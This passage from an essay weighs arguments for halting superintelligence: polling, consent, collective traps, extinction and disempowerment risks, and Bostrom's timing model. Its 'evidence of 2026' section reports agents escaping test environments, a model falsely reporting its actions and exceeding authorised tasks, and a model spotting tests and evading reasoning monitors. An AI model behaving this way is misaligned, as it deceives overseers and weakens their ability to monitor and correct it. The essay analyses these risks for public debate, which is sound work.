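| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | 34% |
| Views that the pollsters classed as "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 12% | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

The widely quoted 64% adds the people who said "never" to those who said "only after". Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) counts the 5% in the bottom row as supporters of the status quo, meaning the present race. When the institute released the results, its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because his 95% includes people who were content with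 normal business development and people with no clear view.

The respondents who knew more about AI were more opposed, so these answers are hard to dismiss as ignorance. Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI can already do, and 72% of the high scorers wanted superhuman AI never to be developed, or only once it was confirmed safe, compared with 49% of the low scorers. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert leaned the other way, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

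Polls about the pace of AI give closely similar results. In 2023, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In the Associated Press–NORC poll of October 2026, which the Los Angeles Times reported, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". YouGov (2026) found majorities for "too quickly" among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' views of AI have become less favourable after two years of improving, most of all among young adults.

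People who think AI is developing too fast may still want its benefits. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 US adults surveyed by CBS News and YouGov in September 2026 wanted AI stopped completely. Most thought the country needed AI to compete, and that it could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. The share who say "never" to superintelligence also depends on the choices that pollsters offer. In an earlier YouGov survey of 1,118 American voters, 63% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. That is about twice the 30% who chose "never" when they could also choose to wait for confirmation of safety. Much of the opposition to superintelligence therefore seems to be a demand for proof that it is safe.

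People's reasons for objecting also matter, because only those who dislike the promised success would still object once the danger had passed. Bryson Gillette asked respondents to rate reasons for and against building superhuman AI. Among the reasons against, 66% considered the possible extinction of humanity a good reason, and 61% said the same of "transformation of human society and values". Similar shares accepted reasons for building it, which makes these figures less encouraging for an advocate of the status quo. Creating abundance was a good reason for 66%, and ending disease, ageing and death, which H.F.'s world rules out, was a good reason for 58%. Most respondents accepted most of the reasons on both lists, so their answers don't show which reason would decide the matter for them.

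Other polls come closer to separating fear from dislike. In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 4,446 US adults in August 2025, 71% were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently", and two-thirds worried that people would give up relationships with one another for AI companions (Newsmax, *Reuters/Ipsos Poll*, 2025). Both could happen even if AI works exactly as its makers intend. In the same poll, 47% called AI bad for humanity (Futurism, *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) says that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the 64% figure on superintelligence. If that is this poll, it supports the figure only loosely, because its published results concern jobs, politics, electricity and companionship.

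Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who should read their medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Most (81%) chose a combination of the two, while 14% wanted only a human and 3% only the AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, attributes this to a lack of trust in AI, and for many people he is probably right. But people would also answer this way if they simply wanted another person involved in their care.

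None of these pollsters asked whether people would want superintelligence if it were certain to be safe and to deliver what its builders promise. The closest evidence is the 30% who said "never" when they could have chosen to wait for confirmation that it was safe. Presumably some of them don't want superintelligence at all, and others don't believe anyone could confirm its safety.

All of these respondents were American, and Americans make up about 4% of humanity. If a change that affects everyone needs everyone's agreement, their opinion can't settle the question either way. People haven't agreed to superintelligence, since nobody has asked them. But the claim that they would refuse is well supported only for the United States, and even there the evidence mostly shows that people would refuse under present conditions.

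### Whether using AI is a way of accepting it

More than a billion people use AI every week. Economists often trust what people do (their *revealed preference*) over what they tell a pollster (their *stated preference*), and by that standard a large part of the world seems content with AI. In the United States, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Many of these users must also be worried about AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that, of 1,001 registered voters polled in December 2025, 48% used AI at least monthly and 63% were extremely or very worried about it, so at least 11% were in both groups.

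The idea that use implies agreement is old. John Locke thought that a man who merely travels on a country's roads has tacitly agreed to obey its government. David Hume replied that one might as well say that a man carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea. How strongly people's use of AI shows that they agree to it depends on how bad it has become to go without it.

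Economists have found a way to measure this. Suppose a person's benefit from a product is u(x, X), where x is 1 if she uses it and 0 if she doesn't, and X is the share of other people who use it. Leaving price aside, the usual measure of what the product is worth to her is u(1, X) − u(0, X), the difference between using it and going without while other people's use stays the same. Whether she is glad that the product exists depends on u(1, X) − u(0, 0), which compares her present situation with a world where nobody has it. If other people's use makes life worse for those who abstain, the usual measure overstates how much she benefits from the product's existence. When the first difference is positive and the second is negative, she is in a *collective trap*, in which she gains by using something that she would rather nobody had.

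Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for such traps in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while others kept theirs. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the university, including the respondent's own. On average, users were willing to pay for this, $24 for TikTok and $6 for Instagram. Together the figures imply that TikTok users value avoiding being left out at about $79 over the four weeks.

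Not everyone was in a trap, since 60% of TikTok users were willing to pay for a general shutdown but only 46% of Instagram users were. When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, users wanted to keep them even on the second measure, so the students weren't just expressing a dislike of technology companies. The general shutdown never took place, because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university and the researchers didn't manage that at any. Respondents in the Instagram study had estimated about a 45% chance that the researchers would reach that share. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may differ from the rest.

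In a related experiment on AI, reported in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked roughly 2,000 parents of teenagers, mostly in the United States, how much they would pay for three months of a premium AI service for their child if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers used AI. Parents offered over 60% more at the 80% level than at the 20% level. Some parents also learned of a field experiment in which students who had studied with AI scored nearly 20% lower on a later test without it. This made them much more pessimistic about AI's effects on learning, but they offered about as much for the subscription as before.

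The researchers also asked whether parents would prefer that "no student was allowed to use AI tools" and that students learned as they used to. Among parents who hadn't heard about the lower scores, 44% said yes, compared with 57% of those who had. Many parents were therefore buying something that they would rather have forbidden to everyone. Yet when Bursztyn and colleagues asked such parents why they let their own children use AI, only about 20% mentioned falling behind. This was the most common answer, and the researchers regard the figure as a lower bound, but other parents explained that they supervised the use or kept it away from schoolwork, so they aren't obviously trapped.

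People can also become trapped because the alternatives get worse. *Braess's paradox of generative AI* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which people choose between an AI system and an online forum that becomes more useful as more people use it. In the model, the AI company's most profitable way of training its system can leave users worse off than if the system had never existed. Even then, each user may be choosing sensibly between the AI and what is left of the forum.

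These results show that people can use AI without accepting it, but they don't show that most users are trapped. A trap is most plausible where people compete, as they do in school or for jobs. It is less plausible for someone who asks a chatbot about a rash, because her neighbour's use of a chatbot doesn't harm her. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of Americans thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought they hurt it, which suggests that many people simply find them useful. People's use of AI is therefore a fair objection to restoring the world of 2010, but a much weaker one to a ceiling on future systems. Bryson Gillette found that, among people who wanted superhuman AI either never or only once it was confirmed safe, only 27% had never used AI tools. The rest could like the AI they had without agreeing to what companies want to build next.

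### Earlier changes that nobody agreed to

Nobody voted for the steam engine or the internet, and nobody chose the state or the property laws they were born under. If vast changes need people's agreement, almost everything in the present world lacks it, including the way of life that a status quo advocate wants to keep. She can rightly answer that an old wrong doesn't justify a new one, but she would then be defending a world that, on her own principle, nobody had the right to make.

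People can have a duty to ask for agreement only when there is somebody to ask and something definite to ask about. The industrial revolution came from the separate decisions of thousands of inventors, mill owners and customers, none of whom was deciding whether it should happen, and most of the people it affected had no vote. Superintelligence, by contrast, is the declared aim of a few companies, and governments know about it in advance. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Philip Hunt, a British peer and former minister, cites the standards Britain set for in vitro fertilisation in the 1990s as a case of regulating a powerful technology before it had fully arrived. The precedent is imperfect, since the first child conceived that way was born in 1978, but it shows a legislature deciding on what terms people could use a new technology.

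This answer succeeds, but it narrows the principle. The principle no longer condemns all of history, and it applies to AI only while a few identifiable builders could still wait for the public to decide. If thousands of groups gained the means to build superintelligence, there would again be no single decision for the public to make.

### People who would gain

A halt would also affect people who haven't agreed to it. Someone with an incurable disease might want superintelligence as soon as possible because it could find a cure, and a poor family might reasonably expect more from cheap AI doctors and teachers than from the world as it is. If no one may impose a vast change on people without their consent, it is hard to see why others may withhold it from these people without asking them.

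An advocate might reply that not building something imposes nothing on anyone. The companies need nobody's permission to stop, and a sick person has no general right to have strangers invent a cure. This reply works if the companies stop by choice. But a legal halt is an act that needs a justification too, because the state would use force against people willing to build the technology for others willing to use it.

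She can also say that a halt leaves people free to decide later, whereas superintelligence would settle the question. This matters for most people, because if the halt turns out to be a mistake, they lose some years of progress and can then change their minds. But the halt is final for anyone who dies during those years, and how much weight that should have depends partly on how age and illness affect the best time to go ahead. The reply is therefore a stronger answer to the poor than to the dying, but because poverty also kills people, this holds only if the halt is fairly short.

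Either course would be imposed on some people against their will, so a rule that each person must agree, as a patient does before surgery, gives no reason to prefer one over the other. A weaker principle, that everyone affected should have a say, still rules out letting a few companies decide alone, or a minority that dislikes the future they offer. An advocate who relies on consent must therefore accept that she could lose. If two-thirds of humanity, properly informed, voted for superintelligence, the argument would give her no grounds for stopping them, though she might still claim a right to live apart from it.

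### People who are not yet born

Most of the people whom the decision affects may not exist yet, and they can't vote. Every large decision binds later generations without asking them, which is sometimes given as a reason to doubt that consent matters here at all, but some decisions are easier for those generations to reverse than others. Children born under a halt could later look at the evidence and lift it, while children born after superintelligence couldn't undo it if it is irreversible. Someone who cares about the agreement of future people therefore has a reason to wait, unless waiting destroys their chance to choose, as it would if humanity first died out from a disease that better AI could have stopped.

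The same reasoning counts against a permanent halt. If a generation deliberately made its ban impossible to repeal, it would impose a future on its descendants without their agreement, which is what it accuses the AI companies of doing to everyone. A conditional moratorium avoids this if one of the conditions for lifting it is public agreement, and later generations can give that agreement. H.F.'s 10,000 years cover some 400 generations, and each would have as good a claim to decide as the present one.

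## The argument from danger and irreversibility

The argument from consent depended on the premise that nobody could undo superintelligence once it existed. Most people who want to stop AI also believe that superintelligence would probably end in a disaster that nobody could repair. People can believe this even if they aren't fond of the world as it is now.

### Losing control

The starkest version of this argument is in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), which concludes that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like present methods and understanding.

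The argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers run a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from the numbers what the finished system will do in a new situation. The next premise is that training on hard tasks produces systems that behave as though they want things. A system that finds another route when the first one fails will score better than one that gives up, so training favours persistence. The system need not feel anything to behave this way, just as a chess program defends its queen without having desires in the ordinary sense.

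Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a system will end up with goals that differ from those its trainers intended. They compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who left descendants and so gave us a taste for sweet, energy-rich food. We then invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them, which would have been hard to predict from the pressure to reproduce. An AI's goals might be just as indirectly connected to its training, and few possible goals would be best served by keeping billions of people alive and free. People use land and energy that the system could use for other things, and they might build a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to win any conflict as easily as chess programs beat the best human players.

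The argument's last premise is that nobody gets a second attempt at building powerful AI. Engineers usually make dangerous things safe by watching them fail. Researchers can study failures in AI that is too weak to overpower its makers, but they can't observe how an AI behaves when it could overpower them until they have built one. If the safety methods they developed on weaker systems don't work on that one, they won't survive to correct them.

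Critics mostly dispute the step from an imperfect AI to a lethal one. The careers charity 80,000 Hours lists several replies in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*. In one, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI can have quite alien motives and still be safe. He thinks we don't have to trust it with the universe, so long as it declines to seize power in the situations it actually meets. Other replies are that companies can test and retrain their models, which evolution couldn't do, and that if AI gets stronger in small steps, each generation gives some warning about the next.

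Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu call the book's stories unfalsifiable. The criticism has some merit, because the theory predicts that a capable AI might behave well until it is too strong to stop, so good behaviour seems never to count against it. But if misbehaviour by today's systems would support the theory, their good behaviour has to count against it at least a little, so how they behave is worth examining.

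### The evidence of 2026

During the summer, agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of the closed environments where the companies were testing them, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it gave a false account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It was also better at complex work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that OpenAI had made progress against "model laziness", in which a system stops before finishing a task, and that Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, found it hard to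 get a model to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. This looks like a small instance of what Yudkowsky and Soares predict, since training for persistence seems to have also produced unwanted persistence.

People who think alignment research can succeed in time may draw the opposite lesson. OpenAI found the fault before release and cancelled the launch because of it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company kept the underlying model and planned further training to reward the right behaviour. Engineers in other fields also work this way and often end up with safe products.

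It only works while the tests measure what they appear to measure. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model that OpenAI released in November, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model can tell a test from real use, its good results are weaker evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

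Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models at low, up from very low in February, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes. Among its limitations, the report lists the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. In October, three researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that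 its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, but removed nothing.

If a model is judged safe because its abilities are limited, that judgment holds only while they remain limited. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating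 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. That would leave alignment researchers less time, but how much less is unclear. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small speed-up in its own models, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

The companies don't claim to have solved the problem. OpenAI wrote that the industry's progress on alignment and monitoring would not justify scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for slower gains in capability. Amodei still wants Anthropic at the frontier because he thinks a leading company that builds responsibly raises the standard for the rest. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks this strategy is good if the problems are hard but solvable with Anthropic's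 methods, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if those methods can't solve them.

Nothing that happened in 2026 settles which it is. The leading companies can't yet reliably keep a model within its limits, which gives some support to the premise that training doesn't produce what the trainers intend. But exceeding the limits of a task is very different from pursuing goals that leave no room for people. The companies' models don't yet seem able to cause a catastrophe on their own, and nobody has observed a system strong enough to test the rest of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

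### Losing influence without a revolt

If researchers succeed in making every AI system do what its owner asks, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would no longer apply. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that would remain.

Economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. Firms need workers and have to pay them, and the workers spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even a dictator a reason to educate people and to avoid provoking them too far. We have never seen these institutions without that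 need, so it is easy to overlook how much it contributes to their serving people.

If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms and governments no longer need people to do it. A firm that insists on human staff, or on close human oversight of its AI, loses business to one that doesn't. Income moves from workers to whoever owns the AI, or to the AI systems themselves if they come to control resources, and firms produce what those with the income want to buy. Governments can draw their revenue from AI profits and use machines to run their offices and police forces. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. A regime with automated security forces also doesn't have to worry that soldiers will refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

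Kulveit and colleagues argue that the natural remedy, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, would protect citizens from the market but leave them more exposed to the government. Citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues don't expect culture to compensate for this, since AI companies could spend their growing wealth on influencing both politics and public opinion.

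In the milder outcome, which they call *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable but have less and less influence over what happens. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more expressive than ever but marginal within the states around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. Early prosperity would not be much reassurance. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as automation begins, then collapse before it is complete.

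All of this can happen even if each AI system faithfully carries out its instructions. Those instructions come from competing firms and governments, so the overall result can still drift away from what people want. An owner who would like to keep her staff may replace them with AI anyway once her rivals have replaced theirs. This can also happen before superintelligence, once AI is better value than people at nearly everything. That is roughly AGI, so a law that banned only superintelligence would come too late.

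This argument helps the status quo advocate more than the other one does, because it would still hold even if AI were proven to be aligned. It also gives her a new reason to want people to remain needed. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, ordinary people have leverage over the powerful because they are needed, and that leverage matters even to people who don't care about the present way of life.

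The weakest step is the inference that governments will stop serving people they no longer need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. That may be because pensioners vote, and because those governments still depend on workers, who expect to need pensions themselves. Norway is a better counterexample, since it has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens. If that is why it stayed democratic, voters elsewhere might protect themselves by securing a share in the ownership of AI, and stronger political rights, while governments still need them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures with the same aim, including limits on AI's influence, but admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

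*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. This is a fair criticism of a forecast, but it does not weaken the case of an advocate who uses the scenario to argue that people should interrupt that progress.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI behind both arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades to spread. New methods first have to be turned into useful products, and adoption comes later still, because organisations have to change how they work and, where mistakes are dangerous, satisfy regulators. They also argue that capability is different from power, since even a very capable system can act only through the access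 that people give it or fail to deny it. They expect much human work to become specifying and supervising what AI does, and they think firms will want to keep control because AI they can't control is bad for business. They would rather make society better able to withstand failures than try to keep the technology in a few hands, which they think would make the world more fragile.

Evidence from 2026 fits part of this argument. Mother Jones describes frontier models as already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, but notes that AI's effects are sometimes harder to see in data on real-world applications. We would expect such a gap if adoption lags invention. Slow adoption also weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that there will be only one try, because people would have years to catch mistakes. It weakens the argument of Kulveit and colleagues much less, because they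 already assume gradual change. The danger they describe comes from successful adoption, and spreading it over decades doesn't help if the pressure is always towards using fewer people.

The two sides disagree about whether human supervision will be profitable. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee, so firms that skip oversight will pull ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those firms to suffer for it. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a little evidence for both sides. OpenAI found that usefulness and control were increasingly in conflict, but it gave up a product for the sake of control. It is hard to say whether companies will keep doing that when the losses are larger.

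*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by writers who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted of their own volition. It also argues that new risks usually resemble old ones and that the remedies are closer at hand than alarmists suppose. The point about remedies is a serious objection, but neither of these two arguments depends on whether the agents acted of their own volition, and the essay itself acknowledges that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

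### What can be undone

Even if nobody can say which of these people is right, a halt has the advantage that people can lift it. OpenAI says it stopped some of its training after the Hugging Face incident, tightened its controls, and restarted a large run on 28 August. By contrast, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed releasing a model for anyone to download in 2025, he said that once the weights (the numbers that make up a model) are out, "they can't be pulled back", Samaa TV reported. A superintelligence could be even harder to recall, because it might resist or because the people who wanted it gone might no longer have any influence over those who ran it. If only one course can be reversed, and better information is on its way, there is a reason to start with that one.

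The strength of this reason depends on the values and probabilities of the outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that life without superintelligence is worth 0, a good superintelligence is worth 100, a disastrous one is worth −300, and the chance of disaster is 20%. Suppose also that waiting ten years reduces the value of the good outcome to 90, because people miss ten years of benefits.

| Course | Calculation | Expected value |
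| --- | --- | --- |
| Build now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 20 |
| Wait, learn whether it is safe, and build only if it is | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 | 72 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and build anyway | 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 | 12 |
| Halt, and never be able to lift the halt | — | 0 |

Building now is a good bet on these figures, but waiting is much better, provided that people learn something and act on it. If ten years of research produced a test that never rejected a safe design and caught a fraction d of the dangerous ones, waiting would be worth 12 + 60d. This exceeds 20, the value of building now, once d is above about 13%. If the research settled the matter completely, waiting would be better even with a chance of up to about 72% that the halt never ended.

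Waiting is worse than building now if nothing is learned in the meantime, because the risk stays the same and the benefits come later. A permanent halt is also worse, because it gives up the expected benefits of building and gains nothing in return. But if the chance of disaster is above 25%, the expected harm of building now outweighs the expected benefit, and even a permanent halt is better. Yudkowsky and Soares think the chance is far higher than that, so they don't need the argument about information to oppose building now. That argument matters more to people who think AI will probably turn out well.

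The example also assumes that everyone waits. If a careless builder went ahead while the careful ones stopped, the chance of disaster could rise during the halt. The treaty drafted at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute is meant to prevent this.

This reasoning supports a conditional moratorium, but it gives a status quo advocate no reason to make the halt permanent. Information has value to people who might act on it. If she would refuse the good outcome as well, the 100 in the table is zero or less for her, and keeping open the option to build is worth nothing to her.

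### The dangers that AI might remove

Life without superintelligence isn't safe either, and some people oppose a halt because they expect AI to remove more dangers than it adds. Scott Alexander's guesses illustrate this argument. He puts the chance of disaster or steep decline within a century without AI at over 50%, and the chance of destruction by AI at about 20%. Suppose the first figure is exactly 50%, the risk is spread evenly over the century, and a successful AI would remove all of that risk. The risk without AI is then about 0.7% a year, or 7% over ten years.

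Building AI now would then give humanity an 80% chance of surviving. A ten-year halt does better if it cuts the danger from AI from 20% to below about 14%, which seems a modest goal for ten years of research. But the other dangers keep accumulating during a halt. After about 32 years they add up to 20%, so a longer halt does worse than building now even if research has made AI perfectly safe. On these numbers, a long pause is sensible but a permanent halt is a mistake.

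The assumptions favour AI. Alexander's 50% includes steep decline, which, unlike extinction, people might recover from. A successful AI might not remove every other danger, and developing it can add to some of them. Engineered pathogens are at the top of Alexander's list, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without the filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons. Narrower AI, of the kind a capability ceiling would allow, might also help with vaccines and detecting outbreaks. Bostrom, however, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. If deaths from ageing count as part of the danger, people should accept only a shorter halt. Anyone who wants a halt to last for H.F.'s 10,000 years has to show that the other dangers are far smaller than Alexander thinks, or that people can reduce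 them without powerful AI.

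## What stopping would cost

About 62 million people die every year from disease, ageing and other causes. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a ten-year halt would lead to hundreds of millions of preventable deaths. This is the basis of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which is probably the most careful case against stopping. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody builds it.

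The argument is surprising from Bostrom, whose earlier work persuaded many people that extinction would be uniquely bad because of all the future lives it would prevent. Here he takes a person-affecting view and asks only what would be best for people alive now.

### Forty years against 1,400

The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since life expectancy is roughly 73 and half the world is younger than about 30. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence that went well would bring everyone's yearly risk of death down to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 1 in 1,400, so people would live another 1,400 years on average and die mostly from accidents and other outside causes. Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it then raises life expectancy if

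(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The general version allows for changes in how good life is. Let m₀ be a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ her yearly risk after a successful launch, so that she can expect 1/m₀ or 1/m₁ more years. Let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Refusing to launch gives her q₀/m₀ in expectation, and launching gives her (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better if

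x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If m₀ is 1/40, m₁ is 1/1,400 and quality of life stays the same, the limit is again 97%. If life afterwards is twice as good, it rises to almost 99%.

These limits depend heavily on what medicine achieves. Bostrom also considers the case where superintelligence doesn't stop ageing but gives people 60 more years of life instead of 40. The highest acceptable risk is then 33% if life is no better than before, and 67% if it is twice as good. People would still gain from launching if the chance of destruction were 20%, as Alexander guesses, but not if disaster were close to certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares think.

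### How long to wait

The options so far have been to launch today or never to launch. Most people who want a halt would rather wait until the risk is lower. Bostrom models this option by weighing the progress of safety research against the deaths that occur during the wait.

Let p be the risk of disaster if the launch happened now, and let research reduce it at a steady rate r (a cut of 10% a year makes r about 0.105). His equation for the best launch date amounts to a simple rule, which is to keep waiting as long as

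r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

The left side is the risk that another year of research removes. On the right, m₀ × (1 − p) is the chance that a person dies during that year and so misses a launch that would have gone well. The small term m₁ accounts for the year of life a person gets while waiting. So people should launch once p has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

| Yearly cut in risk from research | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
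| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The published table has 14.3 years in the top right corner. A reader who reran the model found the mistake, and the formula does give 31.4.)

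Long delays make sense only when the danger is high and research is slow but not useless. If research is fast, the danger is soon gone, and if it barely works, people die during the delay while the danger hardly falls. But the launch risks in the table are alarming. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, which may be optimistic, the best time to launch is when there is still a 19% chance that everyone dies.

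Bostrom then adds complications to the basic model, which gives a wait of eight months if the starting risk is 20% and research cuts it by 10% a year. If people care 3% less about each successive year of their future, the wait grows to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries they stand to gain count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, there should be no wait. If people also dislike gambling with their lives, as most do, the wait is 1.1 years. None of these changes produces a delay of decades unless the starting risk is much higher.

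But Bostrom doesn't expect safety research to proceed at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it and use it in their research, so he assumes a few months of very fast progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a long slowdown. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research until then cuts the risk by 5% a year. From a starting risk of 50%, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years. If people could also speed up the five years before AGI, the best plan would be to skip them entirely and then pause for the same 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

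Other assumptions reverse that advice. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a month's pause helps most at the start of the period of rapid AI progress, when it raises the chance of survival by about an eighth. By the sixteenth month a pause does harm, because the systems already running are dangerous and there is little further danger for research to prevent. Moving computing power into safety research more than doubles the benefit of pausing in the first month. The paper acknowledges that later pauses could be better if stronger models made safety research much more productive, as Bostrom assumes. Models that recognise when someone is testing them weaken that assumption, because researchers studying the finished system might still learn less than he hopes.

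Imperfect safety tests have some value in Bostrom's model too. Decision-makers who respond to the results launch sooner if a system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. This fits the earlier argument for a conditional moratorium, though the delays are far shorter than most of its supporters have in mind.

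### Who can afford to wait

Under the rule, the best launch date depends on how long a person has left to live, which varies widely around the average of 40 years. Suppose the risk of disaster is 50% and research cuts it by 10% a year. For a woman with ten years left, m₀ is 1/10, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 48%, about four months from now. For a student with 60 years left, m₀ is 1/60, and the best time is when the risk has fallen to 13%, almost 13 years from now, when the woman will probably be dead.

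Illness has the same effect as age. People whose lives are hard now, such as the poor, have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. The poor also tend to die sooner, even after adjusting for the younger populations of poor countries. So Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. If a society gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off, as many moral theories say it should, it has a reason to launch earlier.

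Old people may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake. Bostrom thinks this roughly cancels out, because young people also love their parents and grandparents and may accept more risk to save them.

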